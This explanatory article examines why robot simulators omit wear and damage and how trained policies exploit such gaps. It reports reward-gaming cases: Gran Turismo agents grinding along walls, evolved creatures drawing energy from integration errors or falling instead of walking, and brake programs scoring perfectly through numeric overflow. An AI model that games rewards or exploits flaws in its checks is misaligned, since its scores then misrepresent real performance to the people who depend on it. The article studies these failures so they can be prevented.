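# Missing wear and damage models in simulators and the exploits that policies learn from them

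## What a robot simulator computes and what it leaves out

Many robots learn to walk, fly or handle objects in a simulator, a program that calculates how a body moves under the forces from its motors and surroundings. These simulators predict motion fairly well but normally ignore the wear and damage it causes to the machine. A simulated motor can run at full torque forever, and a simulated leg is undamaged after ten thousand bad landings. Training methods search for the behaviour with the highest score, and damage that the simulator never calculates does not lower the score. A real robot that copies the winning behaviour may overheat its motors or strip its gears. An *exploit* is behaviour like this, which scores well only because the simulator omits or miscalculates something that would prevent it or make it undesirable in reality.

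### The training loop

A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. In reinforcement learning, the usual way to train one, the policy tries actions, a formula called the *reward function* scores each moment, and the training program adjusts the policy towards actions that scored well. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, estimate that learning a stable two-legged gait takes tens of millions of interactions. On a physical robot, that much trial and error would speed up mechanical wear, risk catastrophic failures and require people to keep resetting the robot. Avoiding wear is therefore one reason to move training off the hardware, but doing so also means that the policy doesn't experience wear as it learns.

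The loop starts from a *state*, the numbers that describe the robot at one instant, mainly the angle and speed of each joint and the position and speed of the trunk. The policy receives some of these numbers and outputs an *action*, often a target angle for each joint. A simulated controller converts the targets into torques, or turning forces. The physics step then advances the state by a few thousandths of a second. In *RuN* (2025), a study of humanoid walking, the physics runs at 200 steps per second and the policy acts 50 times per second, so four physics steps follow each action. The reward function scores the outcome, and the loop repeats until the robot falls or time runs out. A *reset* then puts the robot back in a starting pose. The time between two resets is an *episode*.

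Thousands of copies of the robot run this loop in parallel on a graphics processor, and all of their experience trains the same policy. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used this method to train humanoid walking policies in a quarter of an hour on a single graphics card. Episodes lasted at most 20 seconds and ended early if anything but the feet touched the ground. The reward function had fewer than ten terms. It added points for following the commanded speed and turning rate, lifting the feet properly and not falling, and subtracted points for extreme poses, badly placed feet, a tilting torso and abrupt changes in the policy's commands. None of these terms measures torque, heat or the force of a footfall. The penalty on abrupt changes probably reduces strain on the hardware somewhat, though its purpose is smooth control.

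The last stage is *sim-to-real transfer*, in which a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical robot. NVIDIA's teaching module *What Is Sim-to-Real?* defines the sim-to-real gap as the difference in performance between the two settings. This measure can miss damage, because a robot can perform well for some time while damaging itself.

### What the physics step calculates

*Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning* (Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues) distinguishes the physics engine, which approximates physical interactions between objects, from the simulation framework, which adds robot models, sensors and tasks. Google DeepMind's MuJoCo is an engine, while NVIDIA's Isaac Lab is a framework around the PhysX engine. Both usually represent a robot as rigid bodies connected by joints.

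MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the engine's documentation, gives the equation of motion as

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀ f

Here v̇ is the acceleration of the joints, M is their inertia, and c combines gravity and the forces that arise from rotation. τ is the force that the motors and other sources apply. f is the force at contacts and other constraints, which Jᵀ converts into its effect on each joint. Finding f is the hard part. Once the engine has f, it can calculate the acceleration and use it to advance the simulation by a small time step h. In the standard simple scheme, the new velocity is the old velocity plus h times the acceleration, and the new position is the old position plus h times the new velocity. A smaller h makes the simulation more accurate but slower.

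Past events can affect a simulated robot's future only through what the engine carries from one step to the next. The *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation lists everything that advances in time: positions, velocities, the activation of certain actuators (motors or muscles that drive joints), a buffer of past signals for modelling delays, the clock, and any variables that a plug-in declares. The standard list has no entry for a crack, a worn gear tooth or a loosened bolt. Activation comes closest to an internal condition of the body, but for a muscle it records only how strongly the muscle is switched on, so a simulated muscle that has pulled at full strength for an hour pulls as hard as a fresh one.

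Simulated contacts leave no lasting marks. MuJoCo's documentation describes a finger that pushes into soft material, withdraws faster than the material can recover, and pushes again. In reality, the second push would meet the dent left by the first. The engine treats every object as having regained its shape before the next contact, so it cannot represent lasting dents or cracks.

Simulators do provide detailed data on loads. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes contact sensors that report the forces between bodies, and actuator models that include friction and limits on speed and torque. One of these models lowers the available torque as the motor spins faster, as in a real direct-current motor, without simulating the motor's internal electrical and mechanical dynamics. Damage estimates use force, torque and speed as inputs, but a standard engine has no rule for converting load into damage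 and no variable for storing the accumulated total.

Motor temperature has recently become a partial exception. MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026) dates an optional motor model to version 3.7.0, released on 14 April 2026. As Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* sets out, the temperature T of the motor's windings can now be part of the state, and it changes at the rate

dT/dt = P/C − (T − Tₐ)/t

where P is the heat from the current, C the heat capacity, Tₐ the temperature of the surroundings and t a time constant. Heat raises the electrical resistance of copper by about 0.39% per degree. A rise of 100 degrees therefore cuts the torque of a stalled motor at fixed voltage by a bit more than a quarter. That is the only effect. Real actuators restrict the current as the windings approach their maximum temperature, and Google DeepMind lists this restriction among the things the model leaves out.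 The simulated motor can pass the temperature at which a real one would shut down or fail, and keep turning.

### Why the damage is missing

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) observe in *OopsieVerse* that most simulators neither model nor measure damage. Specialised programs can compute fracture or heat damage, but they need detailed material properties that robotics simulators do not have, and analysing structural loads accurately takes a lot of computation. The *OopsieVerse* plug-in, DamageSim, instead makes a rough estimate from quantities such as contact force. Any extra calculation must also run in every parallel copy of the robot. At 200 physics steps per second, 8,192 copies need about 1.6 million steps for every second of simulated time. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) reports that, with 8,192 copies,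 faithfully simulating the leg linkages of a small humanoid slowed the simulation. The detail was still useful, because policies trained without the play in the mechanism proved brittle on the hardware. That simulation only had to reproduce how the linkages move, and simulating how they break would be harder.

Material fatigue, the cracking of a part under repeated loads that would each be harmless alone, shows how much is involved. Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, wanted a robot to use tools in ways that make them last. Their program first divides the tool into a mesh of small elements and computes the stress in each one over the whole episode. It then sorts each irregular stress history into cycles of definite size. For a cycle of size s, a curve specific to the material gives the number of cycles to failure, N = a·s⁻ᵇ. If b were 5, doubling the stress would divide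 the tool's life by 32. Finally the program adds up the damage by Miner's rule,

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

where n is the number of cycles of each size that the element went through. In theory the element fails when D reaches 1. All this requires a geometric model of the part and the constants a and b for its material, whereas the equation of motion needs neither constant. Wu and colleagues could run the calculation only after each episode had ended, because it depends on the complete stress history.

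Even a perfect damage model would show little damage within one episode. If a leg part survives a million footfalls, a robot that puts each foot down once a second uses up 20 millionths of the part's life in a 20-second episode, and would have to walk nonstop for more than eleven days to destroy it. Motors heat up faster than parts wear out, but a motor with a thermal time constant of ten minutes, for example, gets only about 3% of the way to its final temperature in 20 seconds.

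Resetting the simulator erases any state that built up during an episode. In MuJoCo, a reset restores the reference pose and sets the rest of the state to zero. The optional motor model stores temperature as a rise above the surroundings, so the motor starts every episode cold unless the user sets another value. Running many copies in parallel does not build up long-term use on any one robot. Four thousand copies would produce a million footfalls in about four minutes of simulated time, but these would be spread over thousands of legs, and each reset returns the legs to new condition.

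Discounting further reduces the weight of late harm in training. Training methods multiply a reward that lies k decisions ahead by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. Seo and colleagues found that γ = 0.97 helped with walking. With that value and 50 decisions per second, a breakage ten seconds ahead would count for about one four-millionth of its nominal penalty, far too little to change the stamping that led to it.

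A simulated robot can start out worn. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give every joint a health value and scale down its actions accordingly. On the two-legged robot Cassie with heavy degradation, their method was more robust, scoring 40.50 against 3.94 for a policy trained on healthy joints. But the experimenters set the degradation, and rough use does not cause it. The same is true of ordinary domain randomisation, which varies physical parameters such as motor strength from one episode to the next. A policy trained this way learns to cope with a weak motor but not how motors become weak.

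### Three kinds of fault

A missing damage model is easy to confuse with two other simulator faults. All three produce robots that perform well in simulation but fail in the laboratory, and each needs a different fix.

A *numerical error* is a mistake in the arithmetic of the physics. The MuJoCo release that added the motor model also added a new way of calculating the rotation of loose objects. It held outside forces constant during each step, so objects could wrongly gain energy when they touched something or moved through a fluid. According to the MuJoCo changelog, the developers restricted the method in May 2026 and replaced it in July. A policy rewarded for keeping an object spinning could in principle have exploited this error, much as evolved virtual creatures exploited the integration errors of older simulators.

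A *wrong parameter or limit* is a bad number entered into a simulator whose equations and arithmetic are sound. For example, motor datasheets typically list a continuous current limit, which the motor can sustain indefinitely without overheating, and a peak limit, which it can sustain only briefly. Google DeepMind puts the peak limit at typically five to ten times the continuous one. Torque is proportional to current, so if an engineer enters the peak value as the only limit, the simulated joints can indefinitely hold five to ten times the torque that the real joints can sustain.

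A simulator can have a *missing consequence* even when every number it calculates is right. Suppose a walking policy makes the robot stamp its feet. The engine computes the impact force correctly and the torque stays within a correct limit, but the gearbox starts the next step in the same condition as before. Halving the time step or measuring the robot's mass or friction more carefully would not help, because the simulator's state has no variable for damage.

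These checks give a rough way to tell the faults apart. If an exploit disappears when the time step shrinks, it probably came from numerical error; if it disappears when someone corrects a number in the model, it probably came from that number. But some limits are wrong because the simulator leaves out a consequence. A peak current limit is right for half a second and wrong for ten minutes, while the continuous limit forbids a jump that the real robot could make. No fixed number is right for both, so the simulator needs to model temperature and lower the limit as the temperature rises.

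Hardware trials expose some of the three faults more readily than others. A robot that depends on free energy or impossible torque tends to fail at the first attempt, but one that depends on uncounted damage may succeed, since the movement is physically possible for a while. Seo and colleagues had a real humanoid complete a dance of more than two minutes, which is good evidence that balance and timing had transferred but almost no evidence of how long the gears will last. Bao and colleagues list actuator heating and mechanical wear among the gradual drifts that can degrade performance after deployment, by which time the policy has finished learning.

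## Why a learner uses damage that is not counted, with racing games as the clearest case

Behaviour that ruins a real robot can be the correct solution to the simulated version of its task. Writing the real and simulated tasks as decision problems shows where they differ and why more training does not remove the difference.

### The task with and without a damage variable

Let s stand for the simulator's state and a for the action. A real machine also has a condition, which a single number d can summarise: 0 for a new machine and 1 for one that has failed. One step of the real task is then

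s′ = f(s, a, d)

d′ = d + g(s, a)

where the prime marks the value after the step. The function f describes how the machine moves. It includes d because worn machines move differently, for instance when gears develop play or cables stretch. The function g gives the damage from one action and is never negative. (Heat and muscle fatigue fade with rest, so a model of those would need a term that lowers d again.) Once d reaches 1, the machine stops and collects no further reward.

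The *value* of a situation is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy can still collect from there. In the real task it depends on d as well as on s:

V(s, d) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′, d′) ]

Here r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount factor. Value falls as d rises, because a worn machine has less working life left and may get less done in that time. Every damaging action therefore reduces future reward by γ times the difference between V(s′, d) and V(s′, d′). This loss depends on how much work remains. Damage early in a machine's life may eliminate hundreds of hours of future work, but damage in the last second of its last job eliminates almost none.

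A standard simulator fixes d at 0. The equation for d′ disappears, value depends on s alone, and no action, however violent, loses value through damage. A better learning algorithm only finds the best policy for this simplified task more reliably. A better goal may not help either. If an engineer rewards the robot for the total distance it covers before breaking down, the fastest gait still earns the most reward because the simulated robot never breaks down.

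### Profitable and gratuitous damage

A policy can end up doing two kinds of damage that the score does not count. *Profitable damage* comes from behaviour that raises the score. A robot that pushes off harder may walk faster but also load its legs more, so training for speed also increases the load. *Gratuitous damage* comes from behaviour that leaves the score unchanged. Motor commands that jitter around a steady value can heat a motor while the body moves much as before. Training neither encourages nor discourages this jitter, so whether the final policy jitters is largely a matter of chance.

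The remedy depends on whether the damage is gratuitous or profitable. Suppose an engineer subtracts a damage penalty, λ times g, from the reward. Almost any positive λ will deter gratuitous damage, since the penalty only has to break a tie and stand out from the random noise in the scores. To deter profitable damage, λ must exceed the reward that the policy gains per unit of damage. If λ is lower, the policy still does better by causing the damage.

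### A faster gait that wears out the leg

For material fatigue, g comes from Miner's rule, under which each load cycle uses up 1/N of a part's life, where N is the number of such cycles to failure. For example, suppose N for a leg part is inversely proportional to the sixth power of the load, and two gaits have the same half-metre step. Gait A has a speed of 1 metre per second, and the part survives a million of its steps. Gait B is 5% faster, but its peak load is 30% higher, so each step does 1.3⁶, or about 4.8, times as much damage.

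| | Gait A | Gait B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in a 20-second episode | 20 m | 21 m |
| Share of the part's life used in that episode | 0.004% | 0.020% |
| Steps before failure | 1,000,000 | 207,000 |
| Distance before failure | 500 km | 104 km |
| Walking time before failure | 139 hours | 27 hours |

Training that rewards distance per episode selects gait B, although the real robot would walk only about a fifth as far with it as with gait A before the part failed. The exponent of 6 is an illustration, and real exponents vary with the material and the shape of the part. Gait B would cover 46% of gait A's distance with an exponent of 3, and 7% with an exponent of 10. It covers less distance than gait A for any positive exponent.

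Even if a robot takes only one step in ten with the harder gait B, it does 0.9 + 0.1 × 4.8 ≈ 1.38 times the damage of gait A on average, which shortens the part's life by 28%. This estimate uses Miner's rule, which is an approximation because it ignores the order of the loads. In a real part, a few heavy loads can start a crack that lighter ones then extend.

Even a crude damage model would be a large improvement on none. In the same example, gait B gains 1 metre per episode but uses up an extra 0.016% of the part's life. A damage penalty reverses the learner's choice if losing the part's whole life counts for more than about 6 kilometres of walking. With gait A, the part lasts for 500 kilometres, so the engineer could underestimate the damage by a factor of nearly 80 and still get the right gait.

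### When an objective leaves something out

The gait example depends on invented numbers, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a more general result about objectives that leave out something the designer cares about. Their model describes the world as a list of attributes, and a person wants more of each. A constraint prevents unlimited amounts of everything, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot optimises an objective that counts only some of the attributes.

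If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every uncounted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an uncounted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a counted one, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Ending at the floor is not always bad for the person, but a second theorem gives conditions under which it is. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, which holds, for example, when each attribute has suitably diminishing returns. Then, for any level of utility chosen in advance, including the starting level, full optimisation leaves the person below it if at least one uncounted attribute has a low enough floor. In an example with four attributes, the person's utility rises at first and later drops below its starting point, whichever two attributes the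 objective counts. Robot training could follow the same course, because learning to walk at all is worth some wear but the last few per cent of speed may not be.

The theorems describe profitable damage fairly well when speed is the counted attribute and the machine's condition is the uncounted one, but they overstate it in some respects. The proof assumes that the robot can always give up a bit more condition for a bit more speed, but a real gait reaches a top speed beyond which extra strain gains nothing. Gait B wears out the leg about five times as fast per step, which is well short of the worst possible treatment. The theorems also assume that optimisation runs to the end, while engineers stop training when the budget runs out or the gait looks good. And a robot's condition can get no worse than a wreck, which has a finite cost. Someone who races cheap toy robots might reasonably accept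 broken gears for a few per cent more speed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the worst case of gratuitous damage, in which the robot destroys a great deal of an uncounted attribute for a tiny gain, and show that the only safe response is to switch the robot off at once. They get more useful results by assuming an "efficient" robot, which gives up uncounted attributes only in return for counted ones. Under that assumption, an objective that counts the attributes the person currently cares about most improves the outcome, at least for small changes. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee efficiency, and a jittering controller is not efficient. A small penalty on effort is one way to bring a policy closer to it.

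The biggest difference between the model and simulator training is that the attribute missing from the robot's objective in the model still exists in the robot's world. A person can watch that attribute decline and change the objective, which the paper recommends doing regularly. A robot simulator leaves damage out of the world as well. An engineer watching the simulated robot would never see a gear wear down, and would have nothing to add to the objective until someone tested real hardware or built a damage model. The paper's other remedy is to hold the uncounted attributes constant while the robot optimises the rest. Constrained learning, which trains a policy under explicit limits, attempts something similar, but it also needs a measure of the harm.

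### Why simulated scores come out too high

Another formal result concerns simulators whose parameters, such as masses and friction, are uncertain. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) showed that a policy's score in the simulators used to train it is, on average, too high. They called the excess the *simulation optimisation bias*.

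Suppose two policies would both score 10 in reality, but simulator errors shift each estimate up or down by 1, independently and with equal probability. Neither estimate is biased, but the training program keeps whichever policy has the higher estimate. With probability 3/4 at least one estimate is 11, and otherwise both are 9, so the winning estimate averages 10.5. The extra half point comes entirely from picking the maximum of noisy estimates.

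In general, let J(θ, ξ) be the score of the policy with parameters θ in a simulator with physical parameters ξ. Training draws n sets of physical parameters at random and maximises the average score over them, Ĵₙ(θ). The bias is

b = E[ max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max over θ of E[ J(θ, ξ) ]

where E is the average over random draws of ξ. The first term is the best score that training finds, and the second is the best score that any policy could really achieve on average. Muratore and colleagues proved that b is never negative and that it shrinks, or at least does not grow, as n increases. That is an argument for domain randomisation, since a policy has to be lucky in many simulators at once to look better than it is.

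They tested the idea on two laboratory devices, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained in a single simulator solved both tasks in that simulator, but on the hardware they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all 10 with the pole. Policies trained on randomised simulators mostly transferred to the hardware. The trials lasted only 4 seconds with the ball and 8 with the pole, so they did not test durability.

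The proof assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution as the simulators. This assumption fails when every simulator in the random sample holds d at 0, because none of them resembles a machine that wears out through its own actions. As n grows, the bias shrinks, but the error from missing damage stays the same size. In the gait example, randomising friction and mass across a million simulators would still leave gait B 5% ahead.

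Missing damage also differs from the errors in the small example because it can rarely make a policy look worse than it is, whereas a wrong friction value can make a policy look better or worse. The simulated score is therefore too high even before training selects a policy. Training then favours policies with large overestimates, provided that causing the damage brings some gain.

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a 2021 review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, describes two contrasting older views. Koos and colleagues hypothesised in 2010 that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on badly simulated phenomena. Jakobi argued in 1997 that an inaccurate or incomplete simulation can still produce controllers that transfer, as long as they perform reliably in it under suitable noise. For balance and steering, the later success of randomised training gives Jakobi's argument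 considerable support. The argument is weaker for damage, because random noise does not make damage depend on the controller's actions.

### Cars that ground along the walls

Racing games offer the best-documented case of a policy that used collisions because they were penalized too lightly. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes policies trained to drive alone against the clock in a PlayStation game known for realistic car physics. Four consoles ran 20 cars each. The policy received the car's speed and acceleration, its distance from the track edges, the curvature of the road ahead and a signal for wall contact, and it controlled the steering, throttle and brake. A lap takes more than a minute, so lap time gives feedback too rarely to learn from, and the researchers instead rewarded progress along the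 track's centre line at every step.

With progress as the only reward, the policies did not brake for sharp curves. They ground along the walls. The researchers first tried subtracting a fixed amount for wall contact. Depending on its size, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still to avoid any risk of contact. The reward that worked was

reward = progress − c × (speed)², during wall contact

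reward = progress, otherwise

with c a constant. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a car that touches the wall at 200 kilometres per hour loses sixteen times as much as one that touches it at 50. With this penalty the policies learned to brake in time. On one track the best lap took 75.913 seconds, 0.15 seconds faster than the best of more than 52,000 human players.

The failure of the fixed penalties fits the analysis of profitable damage. If the penalty is smaller than the progress gained by hitting the wall, the policy still gains by hitting it. A large penalty can instead teach the policy to stand still, probably because early in training the car hits walls whenever it moves fast, and a score of zero beats a negative total. A fixed penalty also stays the same when the car slows down before an impact, while the energy-based penalty shrinks as the car brakes more,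 so the policy can improve gradually.

Researchers have given two explanations for why the cars used the walls. The first, from Fuchs and colleagues, is that the learner was short-sighted. Their training discounted rewards by a factor of about 0.98 per step, with ten steps per second, so progress five seconds ahead counted for 36% of its full value and progress ten seconds ahead for 13%. Braking loses distance immediately, while the speed lost in a crash reduces progress over the following seconds, which count for less. On this account, grinding along the wall makes the lap slower, and a more far-sighted learner would avoid it.

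In *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021) kept the same penalty, but their reason was to stop the policy from learning to save time by hitting a wall. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) give a similar reason in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, where the penalty keeps the agent from using walls to change direction quickly. On this account, hitting the wall does make the lap faster, and a more far-sighted learner would use the wall with more skill.

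Some evidence supports the explanation by short-sightedness, but it comes from accidental contact with walls. An expert player who studied the policy's racing line told Fuchs and colleagues that when he tried to copy it, he would nearly always touch a wall and ruin his lap. When the researchers delayed the trained policy's reactions by a tenth of a second, it braked too late for the sharpest curve, hit the wall and lost 1.4 seconds. The time a driver loses by clipping a wall while aiming for a clean line reveals little about a driver who plans to lean on the wall from the start. A horizon of several seconds is also long enough to include much of the speed lost in a sharp curve, so the loss cannot have been very large if the policy still gained by grinding along the wall.

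Later work slightly favours the time-saving explanation. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) used a discount factor of 0.9896, again at ten steps per second, so progress ten seconds ahead counts for 35% instead of 13%. The team still kept the wall penalty, and explained that it stops the car from using walls to change direction quickly. This is weak evidence, because teams often carry reward terms over from earlier work without checking whether they still need them. None of these papers reports the direct test, which would be to train a policy without the penalty and with very little discounting, then compare its lap times with those of a clean driver. Both explanations could also be right, for different cars and curves.

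The wall-grinding is better established than the absence of damage in the game. Fuchs and colleagues controlled the game from outside and could not see its model of the car. Neither their paper nor the later ones reports whether collisions could cause mechanical damage, and the policy's inputs included no measure of the car's condition. The game did simulate some loss of acceleration on impact, which the researchers cite as their reason for using kinetic energy. The case therefore shows that policies use collisions when the total disadvantage is too small, but it does not establish that a missing damage model was the reason it was small. Any lasting damage in the game was evidently too mild to deter them.

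Researchers still used wall penalties up to 2025, but in a changed form. Vasco and colleagues and Lee and colleagues multiply the time in contact with the wall by the car's speed, which gives roughly the distance the car slides along it. Lee's team gave this term a weight of 20, against 1 for progress. If both terms use metres, each metre along a wall cancels the reward for 20 metres of progress, so the penalty is almost a ban. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) lists a wall penalty among the eight reward terms of GT Sophy, the Sony agent that beat top human players.

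Ma's team also asked a language model to write reward functions for winning races with good sportsmanship. All 200 penalised collisions and leaving the track. The ten most common kinds of term included progress, smooth driving and clean overtaking, but none measured the condition of the car. The penalties make the driving look careful and would prevent some damage to a real car, but a policy could avoid them and still overheat the brakes or wear out the tyres.

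### A wall ride on a real track

A human driver used the same trick in a real car on 30 October 2022. On the last lap of a NASCAR race at Martinsville Speedway in Virginia, Ross Chastain was tenth and one point short of qualifying for the championship final. He steered into the outside wall, kept accelerating and slid along it through the last two turns. NASCAR records that he finished fifth and qualified by four points. According to Autosport, the lap took 18.8 seconds, about nine tenths of a second faster than the lap that won pole position.

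Chastain said the idea came from *NASCAR 2005*, which he played as a child with his brother Chad on the Nintendo GameCube. The Race's *Bizarre ‘wall-riding’ move puts Chastain into NASCAR folklore* quotes him as saying that in the game "you could get away with it" and that he had never known whether it could work in reality. He told reporters he had not planned the move that week. The link to the game comes from his own account, given straight after the race, but several outlets reported it in nearly the same words.

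On a flat curve of radius R, tyres with grip coefficient μ can hold a car only up to a speed of about √(μgR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A wall adds an inward push, so the car can go faster than its tyres alone would allow. Friction against the wall slows the car, but at Martinsville the gain was larger than the loss. This makes the time-saving explanation of the Gran Turismo policies more plausible, though it proves nothing about that game or its tracks. The move also does not work reliably. According to USA Network's *One Year Later, Ross Chastain Reminisces about Infamous Wall Maneuver at Martinsville*, Carl Edwards tried something similar at Kansas in 2008 and did not win.

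The move damaged the real car, as the GamesRadar headline *NASCAR driver explains his car-destroying Hail Mary* indicates, and a post on a video-game law site at the Allard School of Law pointed out that real life has no "damage off" setting. But Chastain hit the wall in the final corner, when the car had only to reach the finish line. Damage could then have almost no effect on his result in that race, so the move was sensible even with damage counted. A policy trained with d fixed at 0 would have just as little reason to avoid damage in every corner, and would ride the wall on the first of the race's 500 laps as readily as on the last.

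## Evolved creatures and machines that used faulty physics

Researchers were finding exploits in simulated physics by the mid-1990s, about 25 years before the Gran Turismo experiments. They used *evolutionary search*, which breeds solutions instead of training a single policy. The search starts with random candidates, each described by a digital genome that specifies a controller and sometimes a body. The program simulates each candidate and scores it with a *fitness function*. It then copies the genomes of the high scorers with random changes, often mixing two parents, and tests the offspring in the same way.

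Karl Sims, who evolved some of the best-known virtual creatures in 1994, typically used a population of 300, kept the best fifth of each generation and ran 50 to 100 generations. One run could therefore include up to 30,000 trials, each lasting about ten simulated seconds. Such a search usually compares total scores without discounting, so a loss in the last second of a trial counts as much as one in the first. This reduces the short-sightedness that may have led the racing cars to grind along walls, but damage that would appear only after the trial still does not affect the score.

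### Energy from arithmetic errors

Sims built his creatures from connected blocks and used evolutionary search to design both their bodies and the networks that drove their joints. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, reports that some creatures swam unrealistically fast by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator at first used Euler's method, a simple way to update positions and speeds in small time steps, and its errors built up during fast motion.

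A limb that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring shows why twitching paid off. Let x be the limb's displacement, v its speed, h the time step, and ω the number of swings per second times 2π. The simplest form of Euler's method calculates

x′ = x + h v

v′ = v − h ω² x

The limb's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². In reality it would stay constant if nothing drove or slowed the limb, but substituting the new values shows that every step multiplies it by 1 + h²ω². With a step of one millisecond, a limb that paddles slowly, swinging once a second, gains about 4% in energy each second. A limb that twitches ten times a second ends the second with about 51 times its starting energy.

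This was a numerical error, and better arithmetic removes it. The system that Sims published used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and shortens the time step when necessary. His jumping creatures exploited a different mistake, in the collision code. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. This was also an error in calculating the physics, but a shorter time step would not necessarily have fixed it, because the fault was in the collision rule. Sims's web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a video of outtakes in which creatures cheated in unexpected ways.

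Nick Cheney and colleagues had a related problem with simulated soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how small a time step each body needed and gave bodies with few cells a longer step. The search produced robots with only a few cells. During one long step, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. It then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

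A cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink 1 centimetre into the ground during a step of 10 milliseconds. Many engines then push it back with a force proportional to the depth, so the energy they return is proportional to the depth squared, although the cell did no work against that force while sinking. Doubling the step can double the depth and quadruple the energy gained. According to Lehman and colleagues, the repair increased damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step.

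These numerical errors support the argument about missing damage only indirectly. They show that a search will find and amplify an unintended benefit, even one that requires an odd body or an unlikely collision. Being able to use a machine hard without wearing it out is another such benefit. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to view their simulated solutions regularly. This works well for catching free-energy exploits, because a creature that drifts across the floor without legs looks wrong, but less well for catching a gait that looks normal and overloads a gear.

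### Falls that did no harm

Other creatures' exploits were more like those caused by missing damage models, because the movements were physically possible. When Sims first tried to evolve walking, he measured fitness as average speed over the ground. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over instead of walking, and some somersaulted to travel further.

When a thin, uniform pole 10 metres tall topples about its foot, its centre moves 5 metres sideways. Over a ten-second trial, this gives an average speed of half a metre per second without any steps. By conservation of energy, the top of the pole hits the ground at √(3gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the pole. That is about 17 metres per second, or more than 60 kilometres per hour. A taller pole travels further and lands harder, but only the distance affects the score.

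The main fault was that the fitness function counted falling as locomotion. The simulator also lacked a damage model, so no landing could break a creature. A damage model alone might not have prevented the exploit, because a creature had already covered most of the distance by the time it hit the ground. Ross Chastain's wall ride had the same advantage because it came in the last corner. To prevent the exploit, Sims let each creature settle with friction and muscle forces switched off, and started measuring only after its centre of mass stopped sinking.

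Peter Krcah found a similar exploit when he evolved creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures evolved a body like a heavy head on a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times as high as before. A real machine of this shape would land on its heaviest part every time, but the fitness function did not penalize these impacts.

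Lehman and colleagues also describe a robot arm whose gripper had been disabled and could not open or close. The experimenters expected the arm to push a small box around clumsily, but the search found sweeping movements that struck the box with the gripper at an angle that forced the fingers open and left the box held firmly between them. Lehman and colleagues present this as a clever recovery of a lost ability. They do not report what repeated blows would do to a real gripper, and the search scored the arm only on where it could move the box. If the blows would damage the fingers or their gears, the arm scored well by doing harm that the simulator did not model.

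### An aircraft brake scored on stress

In one case, the fitness function did count mechanical stress. Some runways have a cable that a landing aircraft catches with a hook. The cable pulls tape off two drums, and brakes on the drums slow the aircraft. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved small computer programs to control these brakes. After every 10 metres of cable, each program received the length unrolled and the speed of the drum, and set the brake pressure for the next 10 metres. It had to stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second.

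Stopping from 100 metres per second within the 335 metres of available tape takes an average deceleration of v²/2d, or about 1.5 g. The pilot's limit was 2.8 g, so a program that braked too gently at first had little room to brake harder later. The cable and the aircraft's hook also had force limits.

Each violation added a penalty, and a perfect program scored zero. Running off the end of the tape added 80% of the maximum penalty, plus up to another 20% depending on how fast the aircraft was still moving then. A program that nearly stopped the aircraft therefore scored better than one that did not brake at all. Feldt treated the other limits in a similar way, so the total covered the task and three measures of dangerous load.

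Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but almost at once it produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs caused forces too large for the computer to store, so the number overflowed and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft, cable or pilot, although such a force would have destroyed all three.

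An earlier account by the experimenter himself differs in detail. In *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*, Feldt (2002) reports that the programs returned "not a number", a special value for undefined results, at one point in the simulation, which let them reach the goal without spending any energy. The two accounts may describe the same fault. Feldt's published system ran in Java, where a decimal number that grows too large becomes infinity instead of zero, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number". Testing whether that value exceeds a limit always returns false, so a check on the cable force would find no violation. Neither account describes this sequence, but both describe a numerical error that let dangerous or meaningless braking pass as safe.

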